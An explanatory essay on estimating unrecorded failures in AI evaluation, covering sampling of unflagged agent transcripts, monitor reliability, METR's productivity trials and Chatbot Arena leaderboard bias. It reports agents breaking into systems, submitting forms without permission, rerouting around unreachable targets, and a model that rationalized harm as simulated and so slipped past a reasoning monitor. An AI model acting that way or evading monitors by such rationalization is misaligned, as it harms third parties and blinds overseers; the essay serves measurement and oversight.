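Anthropic's wider search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Most of them probably involved no contact with the internet. But an agent can run a program that connects to a server without printing the server's address, and software that looks for addresses would miss that connection. These transcripts still exist, so Anthropic can read a random sample of them.

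#### Events that were never logged

Sometimes the monitoring system itself leaves no record. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes these details from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

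Anthropic still had the raw transcripts from this period and had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. There had been no alerts, so an analyst who counted only alerts might have concluded that nobody had tried to misuse the models. Without the transcripts, the company would have known at most the number of exchanges, and the share involving misuse could have been anything from 0% to 100%. According to the risk report, the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

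Other events never enter a transcript. For example, a program that an agent starts may keep contacting a server after the run ends. A log of network connections would record this, and Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs for Anthropic's evaluations. If agents could not tamper with the logs, these could also serve as the second list in a capture–recapture estimate, since they would include a connection regardless of what the model wrote about it.

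Finally, a developer may find an incident and not publish it. Anthropic asked a Claude model to review a draft of the August risk report. The model objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behavior. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, but readers still can't count or classify that incident.

### Sampling the transcripts that a search skipped

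In *two-phase sampling*, software first runs a quick check on every transcript and flags some. Reviewers then carefully read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. Each failure they find gets an inverse-probability weight, based on the chance that its transcript was selected for review, so a failure found by reading one in every 200 transcripts counts as 200. The analyst chose these probabilities and so knows them exactly, whereas anyone weighting shared chatbot conversations has to estimate them.

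Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts and wants to know how often its agents submitted a real web form without permission. The software flags 200,000 transcripts. Reviewers read all of those and one in 200 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Transcripts reviewed | 200,000 | 49,000 | 249,000 |
| Failures found | 300 | 2 | 302 |
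| Each failure counts as | 1 | 200 | |
| Estimated failures | 300 | 400 | 700 |

If the company had read only the flagged transcripts, it would have reported 300 of the estimated 700 failures. With the sample, the company can also estimate the first phase's *detection rate*, the share of all failures that it flagged, at 43%.

Both estimates are imprecise because they depend on only two failures found in unflagged transcripts. A 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 350 to 1,750, which puts the detection rate between 17% and 86%. If the company read ten times as many unflagged transcripts and found 20 failures, the interval for the total would narrow to about 540 to 920.

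### When the sample contains no failures

Break-ins like the four that Anthropic found are so rare that a random sample of unflagged transcripts would probably contain none. That result is informative, but less so than it sounds. If a share q of the unflagged transcripts contain a break-in, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, zero cases among n transcripts means that the true share is at most:

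q = 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts from Anthropic and found no break-ins, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Among 472 million transcripts, that would be about 14,000 break-ins.

| Random unflagged transcripts read, with no break-ins found | Most break-ins that could remain |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 14,000 |
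| 1 million | about 1,400 |
| 9.2 million | about 150 |
| 120 million | about 10 |

These figures are upper limits, and there is no reason to expect the true number to be close to them. A break-in usually leaves addresses in the transcript, so most break-ins should be in the flagged transcripts. But the table shows that reading another 9.2 million randomly chosen transcripts, as many as Claude had already reviewed, would not rule out 100 more break-ins. To get the limit down to ten, reviewers would have to read about a quarter of the unflagged transcripts.

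Random sampling is much better suited to common failures. For example, finding no forms submitted without permission in 30,000 random transcripts would be enough to conclude that agents do this in no more than one transcript in 10,000.

### Reading risky transcripts more often

Reviewers can find more incidents with the same effort by sampling more heavily from runs where failures are likely. Anthropic warned in its August post that agents often look for another route when a target is offline or a task is impossible. This happened in at least three of the company's four incidents, including the January one, in which the model had made its own target unreachable, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Runs in which the target stopped responding would therefore be good ones to oversample.

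In the web-form example, suppose that 800,000 of the 9.8 million unflagged transcripts come from agents with a web browser, and that these include 380 of the 400 unflagged failures. The company could read one in 20 of them and one in 1,000 of the others, still 49,000 transcripts in total. It would expect to find 19 failures in the browser group, each counting as 20 in the estimate, instead of about two failures each counting as 200. The standard error of the estimate would fall from about 280 failures to about 165.

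Most of the remaining error comes from the 9 million transcripts that seemed safe. They contain only 20 failures, but each one that reviewers found would add 1,000 to the estimate. If they found none, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 3,000 failures, compared with 600 if they had read one transcript in every 200. A developer should therefore keep reading a fair number of transcripts that it considers safe. If it reads none of them, the accuracy of its estimate will depend on whether it guessed correctly where the risk lies.

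For example, in Anthropic's review of the contractor traffic, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Concentrating on the 62 was sensible because dangerous questions are expected in red-teaming. But finding none in the sample of 30 is compatible with concerning misuse in up to about 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts.

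Red-teaming would also have been the best cover for someone with bad intentions. The risk report acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Reading all 378 transcripts in this group would have taken little more work and would have removed the sampling error. It would still have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and The Next Web's account doesn't mention any sampling of unflagged transcripts.

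### Testing a search on known and planted cases

For very rare incidents, it can be more practical to measure how well the search works than to sample what it skipped. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents that the company already knew about. If the search detected each incident independently with probability d, it would find all four with probability d⁴, which is 5% when d is 47%. The result therefore rules out detection rates below 47% with 95% confidence. At a 47% detection rate, the four known incidents would suggest another four or five that nobody had found.

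The true detection rate for unknown incidents could be lower than 47%, because the four known ones were not a random sample. Anthropic had found them by searching transcripts, so they were the kind of incident that such searches can find, and it could design the wider search with them in mind. Capture–recapture fails for the same reason. The earlier searches and the wider one found the same four incidents, so the formula gives a total of exactly four.

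A developer can run a larger test by planting known incidents, as in the hypothetical audit of two companies' failure counts. The more planted cases the search finds without a miss, the higher its detection rate must be:

| Planted cases, all found | Lowest compatible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The developer should plant the cases in its raw storage before anyone selects transcripts to search. If it adds them afterwards, the test will measure only how well the software and reviewers perform. Such a test would not have revealed that the July search missed a whole set of transcripts.

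Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to test its newer models, and it could plant transcripts from those simulations. In a replica of one of the hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A hundred runs of each model would produce dozens of realistic cases. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. SecurityWeek reports that the model in the January incident never reasoned that it was in a simulation. A search could score well on the replicas by looking for such statements and still miss an incident like the one in January.

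### When the reviewer is a language model

People cannot read 9.2 million transcripts, and a single one can be very long. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer therefore has to rely on language models for most of the reading, and the models' mistakes are not random.

Anthropic tested this by running new monitors on the transcripts of its known incidents. The monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run has finished, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying of the four. Detection depended on how well the model had rationalized its actions, so undetected incidents would be missing not at random and could well be the worst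 ones.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a remedy. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to read these outputs as signs of a real system. A second reviewer that saw the commands and their results, but not the model's reasoning, would probably catch some cases that the first one missed. It would also help with the January incident, where a reviewer looking for signs of doubt would have found little because only 1% of the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party.

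A second review adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. If a language model misses a certain kind of incident among the flagged transcripts, it will probably miss the same kind in a random sample of the others. If it missed a random 20% of cases, the 14,000 in the earlier example would rise only to about 17,700. But if it never recognizes a certain kind of incident, the rule of three places no limit on incidents of that kind. People should therefore read part of the random sample. They could read only a small number of transcripts, and finding no failures in 1,000 would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, but they could notice kinds of incident that the model misses.

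AI reviewers also raise false alarms. If Claude had wrongly reported one in every 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 920 false alarms to work through. When there are too many to check, an analyst can correct the total instead, using detection and false-alarm rates measured on transcripts that people have already labeled:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

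The same formula produced the two corrected versions of OpenAI's 0.15% figure for users with signs of suicidal planning. Raising the assumed false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.1% halved the corrected figure. Because the correction is so sensitive to this assumption when failures are rare, checking the reports by hand is usually better.

People who check reports by hand also make mistakes. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers could make the same mistake with transcripts, especially if they have just read hundreds of false alarms. A developer can measure how often this happens by planting some real cases among the reports it gives its staff. It can also have a second person reread a random sample of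 the reports the first person dismissed.

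## A productivity experiment that developers declined to join

Selective recording can distort experiments as well as databases. In August 2025, METR began a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks where AI would help most. METR believes the trial understates the benefit of AI but cannot tell from the results by how much.

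### Two trials, two answers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, for which METR paid them $150 an hour.

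The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The result applies to tools that are now long out of date, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers estimated the change with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

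Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The forecast adjusts for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, so comparing raw averages gave a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%.

For the second trial, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

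| | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. For returning developers, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 with it. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the data are also compatible with AI making no difference.

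The change from +19% to −18% does not cleanly measure how much the tools improved, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, for a third of the pay, and they may have chosen different kinds of tasks.

### Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks

Every randomized trial has missing data by design. A developer does each task only once, so nobody sees how long the task would have taken under the other condition. Random assignment makes these unseen times missing completely at random, so the two groups of tasks are comparable. But this applies only to tasks that developers submit and then finish.

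Some developers refused to take part, and METR found that a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial had already said they were unlikely to join another for that reason. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI explain most of the refusals, and that the pay cut probably contributed.

Developers who did join could still withhold tasks before the coin flip. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

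Randomization does not correct for refusals or withheld tasks. The comparison among submitted tasks is still fair, so −4% could be a good estimate for those tasks. But it does not describe all the work of the developers in the study, or the work of those who declined to join. Whether a task enters the trial depends on how much the developer expects AI to help with it. If those expectations are even roughly right, the effects of AI are missing not at random, and collecting more tasks in the same way would not remove the bias.

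Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they bias the comparison between working with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose each condition has 100 tasks, half of which take one hour and half five hours, and AI makes no difference to how long they take. The average is three hours in both conditions. If developers abandon 20 of the five-hour tasks they have to do without AI, the average for that condition falls to 2.5 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 20% longer. METR's adjustment for forecast difficulty would remove this error if the developers had known which tasks were long, but not if they gave up on tasks that turned out to be harder than expected.

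This problem was small in the first trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed all their tasks had a similar slowdown of 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard, but said the rule on AI was not why they dropped them.

### How much the withheld tasks could matter

If the tasks are equally long without AI, the overall change is an average weighted by the number of tasks:

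overall change = (share submitted × change in submitted tasks) + (share withheld × change in withheld tasks)

Suppose developers withheld 40% of their tasks, and AI would have cut the time for those by 50%. If the change for the submitted tasks is −4%, the overall change is 0.6 × (−4%) + 0.4 × (−50%), or about −22%. If the withheld tasks would also have taken twice as long as the others without AI, they would count for more, and the overall change would be about −30%.

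The 40% is invented. METR reported the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks would be missing:

| Share of tasks withheld | AI cuts their time by 20% | AI cuts their time by 50% | AI cuts their time by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | −9% | −12% |
| 40% | −10% | −22% | −34% |

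These calculations assume that AI actually helps more with the tasks developers withheld. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's average effect, but they were better at ranking tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, of about a third or more.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a similar pattern in the second trial. It estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast savings of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. For the developer who benefited most, the reduction was 25%. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty of these estimates, so the gap between 12% and 5% is only suggestive.

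TFD also made a rough allowance for missing data. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing half resembled those that benefited most in the sample, the overall reduction in time would be about 20%. TFD does not present this as a correction, because it has no data on the missing half. The 20% figure is not an upper limit either, because a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two is far outside the range of these estimates.

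METR considers its results a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI. That is reasonable but not guaranteed, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

Saving time on a task is also less useful if the task hardly matters. In a note from May 2026, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. AI then halves the time needed for code, so the engineer writes eight pieces of code and the same four documents. The old workload would take eight hours without AI and six with it, a gain of 33%. The new workload would take 12 hours without AI and eight with it, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides their time sensibly, the value of their work rises by somewhere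 between these two figures. Developers would probably do some of the withheld tasks only because AI had made them quicker. Adding those tasks back would give a better estimate of time saved, but would exaggerate how much more valuable the developers' work had become.

### Modeling who takes part

Economists have a similar problem with wages, which they observe only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting bias as the effect of a term missing from the regression. Heckman's method estimates that term and adds it to an ordinary regression.

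Applied to METR's refusals, the model has one equation for whether a developer joins and another for how much time AI saves them:

a developer joins if a + b × pay + v > 0

time saved = μ + u

Here μ is the average saving among all developers, including those who refuse. The analyst cannot observe v, a developer's willingness to join for reasons other than pay, or u, the difference between that developer's saving and the average. Heckman's simple estimator assumes that v and u follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. In that case:

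average saving among participants = μ + k × λ

The number k is negative if the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to join. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, depends only on the share of developers who join. It is zero if everyone joins, and it grows as participation falls. It equals the height of a standard bell curve at the point that separates those who join from those who refuse, divided by the share who join.

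The equation has two unknowns, μ and k, so the analyst needs at least two different participation rates. Random variation in pay could provide them. Suppose METR offered half of the developers it invited $50 an hour and the other half $150:

| Pay offered | Share who join | λ | Time saved among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20% | 1.40 | 4% |
| $150 | 60% | 0.64 | 12% |

The saving rises by 8 percentage points as λ falls by 0.76, so k is about −10.5. Adding 10.5 × 0.64 to the 12% gives an average saving of about 19% for all developers.

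This result comes partly from the data and partly from the bell curve. The 20% of developers who would join for $50 save 4%. The 40% who would join only for $150 must save 16%, since the average for everyone who joins at that rate is 12%. The remaining 40% refuse both offers, so their estimated saving of about 29% rests on the assumption that the pattern continues. If they actually saved 16%, the overall average would be 14%, and if they saved 50%, it would be 27%.

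The method also works only if pay affects who joins but not how much time AI saves them. Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to affect little besides participation. But a developer on $150 an hour might also submit tasks that they would have withheld at $50, changing the measured saving. METR could prevent that by advertising different rates at random and then paying everyone who joins $150. METR's actual pay cut cannot be used for this method because it was not random and coincided with better AI tools and a new group of developers.

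Such an experiment would have to be large. If the estimate for each pay group were only as precise as METR's estimate for new developers, the corrected saving of 19% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points in either direction.

Without something like randomized pay, the correction depends entirely on assuming a bell curve. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, had this problem when studying the Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Every characteristic that predicted whether participants had jobs could also have affected their wages, so Lee developed a method that requires neither a bell curve nor a variable that predicts employment without affecting wages.

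### Bounds for unequal drop-out

Lee's method addresses data that go missing after random assignment, such as METR's unfinished tasks. It assumes that the treatment can change whether an outcome is recorded in only one direction. For METR, this would mean that any task a developer would finish without AI, they would also finish with it. The tasks finished with AI then include some that the developer would have abandoned without it. Their share is:

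trimming share = (share finished with AI − share finished without AI) ÷ share finished with AI

The analyst does not know which tasks these are, so they consider the two extremes. They first remove that share of the longest tasks from the AI group, then instead remove the same share of the shortest ones. Comparing the remaining tasks with the other group each time gives a lower and an upper bound.

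Suppose developers receive ten tasks in each condition. They finish all ten with AI, in 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 8 hours, and eight without it. The trimming share is therefore 20%, or two tasks.

| | Average with AI | Average without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished tasks | 2.4 hours | 2.5 hours | −4% |
| Without the two longest AI tasks | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | −40% |
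| Without the two shortest AI tasks | 2.9 hours | 2.5 hours | +15% |

Allowing for chance variation, the true change is between −40% and +15%. The range is wide because a few long tasks account for much of the total time, as is common in software work.

The width of Lee's bounds depends on the difference in drop-out between the groups, not on how much data is missing. In the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after assignment, yet Lee's bounds on the program's effect were 4.2% and 4.3%, because nearly equal shares of both groups had jobs. By the end of four years, the data still ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the missing wages, ran from −75% to 80%.

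METR's first trial also had similar completion rates in both conditions. Excluding the 24 deliberately dropped tasks, developers finished 110 of 117 tasks without AI and 136 of 142 with it. Equalizing these rates would mean trimming about 2% of the tasks finished with AI, or two or three tasks. If all 24 dropped tasks had been assigned to the no-AI condition, the trimming share would be 19%. A trial should therefore report drop-out separately for each condition, including tasks that participants dropped for apparently innocent reasons.

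*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, shows how less balanced drop-out can affect estimates. Participants in the control group were more likely to produce results, so the researchers trimmed that group. On one task, removing 23.7% of its results turned the estimated effect of −4.96 into a range from −7.01 to −3.34, which is still clearly negative. On another, removing 29.3% turned an estimated effect of +0.77 into a range from −1.58 to +1.90, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

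The one-direction assumption could fail for programmers. Someone might finish a task by hand but abandon it with AI after an agent has made a mess of the code. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces the assumption with weaker ones. It also describes work that lets the direction differ between groups the analyst can identify, such as experienced and inexperienced users of AI.

Even if the assumption holds, the bounds describe only tasks that developers would finish in either condition, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls the "always-takers". The bounds leave out tasks that developers would finish only with AI, where it may help most. They also cannot correct for withheld tasks or for developers who refused to join.

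### What METR could do instead

METR has proposed six other approaches. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could reduce refusals, withheld tasks and drop-out, because a week without AI is easier to accept than several months. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any. But fixed tasks tend to be simple and self-contained. Becker and colleagues used real work in their trial because the artificial tasks in earlier studies might not reflect real work.

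Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce selection bias in the tasks. But METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part, since some would lose AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because the study would compare 57 developers instead of 800 tasks. Testing AI agents on their own avoids human refusals but does not directly measure how much the agents help people.

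The other two approaches are observational data and questionnaires, and METR has tried both. In February 2026, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code. METR used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, whereas an 18% reduction in task time means working only 1.2 times as fast.

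The transcripts contain only tasks where staff chose to use AI, so they are biased in the opposite direction from the trial, which lost tasks where developers expected AI to help most. METR therefore treats the transcript results as a soft upper bound on productivity gains. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. In a small sample, nearly half of the work was work that staff would not have done without AI.

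A METR survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, did not ask anyone to give up AI. According to METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so non-response replaced refusal as the source of missing data. Respondents may also have misjudged their own gains, as the developers in the first trial did. METR reviewed seven people who claimed especially large gains and could inspect the public work of two. It concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

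Studies that use company records don't need volunteers. In July 2026, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the increase in researchers' total output from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The same formula would give 2.1 if AI-written code were 1.83 times as long for the same function, as a very uncertain estimate from the first trial suggests.

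METR could also change the odds of the coin flip, which is not among its six options. Developers objected to doing half their work without AI, so METR could ask them to do only a tenth of it that way. The trial would then need almost three times as many tasks for the same precision. METR could also let developers choose lower odds of having to work without AI on tasks they dread, as long as those odds never reached zero. Because METR would know the odds for every task, it could correct for them with inverse-probability weights. It should also ask developers to log the tasks they still withhold, with a forecast for each, so that it would at least know how many were missing.

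## Leaderboards and results that are never published

Companies that develop AI models run many tests and choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a widely followed public ranking of language models, a company can privately test several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. An analyst who knows how many versions the company tried can estimate how much that score overstates the model's performance. A company can also leave a safety test out of the documents that accompany a new model. This omission is harder to interpret, because the company may have had an innocent reason for it or may never have run the test.

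### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, π:

chance that A beats B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in the leader's favor, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Two models can be ranked without being compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

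Most matchups end without a vote. *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post by LMArena, the site's operator (now called Arena), reports over 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of matchups. If there were 20 million matchups, about 15% drew a vote. The missing votes don't bias the ranking if users are equally likely to vote whichever answer they prefer. But suppose two models are equally good, and users who prefer model A are 1.5 times as likely to vote, perhaps because its answers are more entertaining. By the odds formula for selective recording, A would then get 60% of the votes and lead by 70 rating points.

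Other matchups never take place because Arena retires models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million matchups and 243 models. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score depends on old prompts, and prompts have changed since then, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

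Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other, so it would win 55% of their matchups if the two kinds were equally common. If D is retired before the second kind becomes common, B will have won most of their recorded matchups. Retiring D halfway through the simulation also changed the rankings of the other three models.

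Arena now weights its data to correct for showing some models more often than others. Weighting cannot supply results for matchups that never happened, such as those between a retired model and models released after its retirement.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies can enter unreleased models under code names, learn their scores, and withdraw them. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4. The Llama 4 version that Meta entered on the public leaderboard was customized to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer.

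Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the model developer Cohere, also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model as an experiment. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but publishing only the higher score is misleading because of that noise. The intervals extend roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so two identical copies would differ by 11 or 12 points on average.

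Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

### The bias from publishing the best score

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, each score has a standard error of 10 points, and the company publishes only the highest score. The chance that a single score is less than z standard errors above the true value is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N scores are below that point is Φ(z)ᴺ. For ten scores, this chance is 50% when Φ(z) is 0.933, or z = 1.5. The published score therefore has a 50% chance of being more than 15 points too high.

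The average error is slightly larger, because the best score is occasionally far too high. With σ for the standard error and φ for the height of the bell curve, it is:

average bias = σ × ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

For ten variants, the integral equals 1.54, so the average bias is 15.4 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average bias, if each score has a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|
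| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found much larger gains, of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with so many votes.

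Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants differ in quality. If their real quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10, the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average variant. Only about 7 of those points are luck, because the winner is usually a better model. Arena is therefore right that testing variants helps companies find good ones, but "good" here means appealing to Arena's voters. Meta's customized entry shows that a company can pursue that appeal with a different model from the one it releases to the public.

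New votes reduce the bias that comes from choosing a variant with lucky early votes. In evenly matched contests, a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. If a variant's first 1,000 votes put its score 15 points too high and Arena adds 2,000 votes after the company has chosen it, the bias falls to 5 points. Discarding the first 1,000 votes would remove the bias completely.

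### What the rules are now

Arena's policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test multiple variants in private and sets no numerical limit. Arena gives the results to the company and ranks only publicly available models. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected "enough" fresh votes after release, but doesn't specify a number. In its 2025 reply, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 votes, and only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel.

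Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. A newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

They deal with much of the bias in published scores, but outsiders still cannot see how many variants a company withdrew or how those variants scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time.

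### Correcting scores at every rank

Luck also affects leaderboards without private testing. When many similar models are scored on the same test, the one that comes first was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck biases the score at each position on a leaderboard. Among equally good models, luck inflates scores near the top and lowers those near the bottom.

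Their method treats a benchmark's N tasks as if they were the only tasks that exist. It draws a smaller number, m, at random with repeats, and ranks the models on those. It then subtracts the top-ranked model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the smaller test. The difference is due to luck, because the method treats the full score as the true one. The researchers average this difference over thousands of draws and multiply by √(m ÷ N), because the smaller test is noisier than the full benchmark. They repeat the calculation for second place, third place and so on, and subtract each result from the published score at that position.

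The draws have to be smaller than the benchmark because the leader's recorded lead is partly luck. With full-sized draws, the method would treat that lead as real, and close rivals would overtake the leader too rarely. With smaller draws, the noise is larger than such small leads.

SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, had 500 tasks and 173 entries in the researchers' snapshot. They drew 268 tasks at a time, so the multiplier was 0.73. Multiplying the winner's average excess of about 1.2 percentage points by 0.73 gives a correction of 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

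Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The method can only re-rank models on the leaderboard. If a company tried ten equally good variants and published one, the other nine would be missing from every draw. With a single entry on the leaderboard, the correction would be zero even if that entry were the best of 50 variants. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add its own bias.

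An analyst who does not know the number of attempts can still run a sensitivity analysis using the table of variants above. The bias grows slowly once the number is large. Going from one attempt to 10 adds 15 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 7 more, so even a rough count from the company would be useful.

An attempt can also be the same model tested with a different prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most developers had reported scores above the median that the researchers obtained across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that a developer could do this without meaning to cheat, by reporting the score from the prompt that had worked best during development.

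### Which safety results are missing

Developers now commonly publish test results in a *model card* or *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They still have wide discretion over what to include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% included technical categories of information, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

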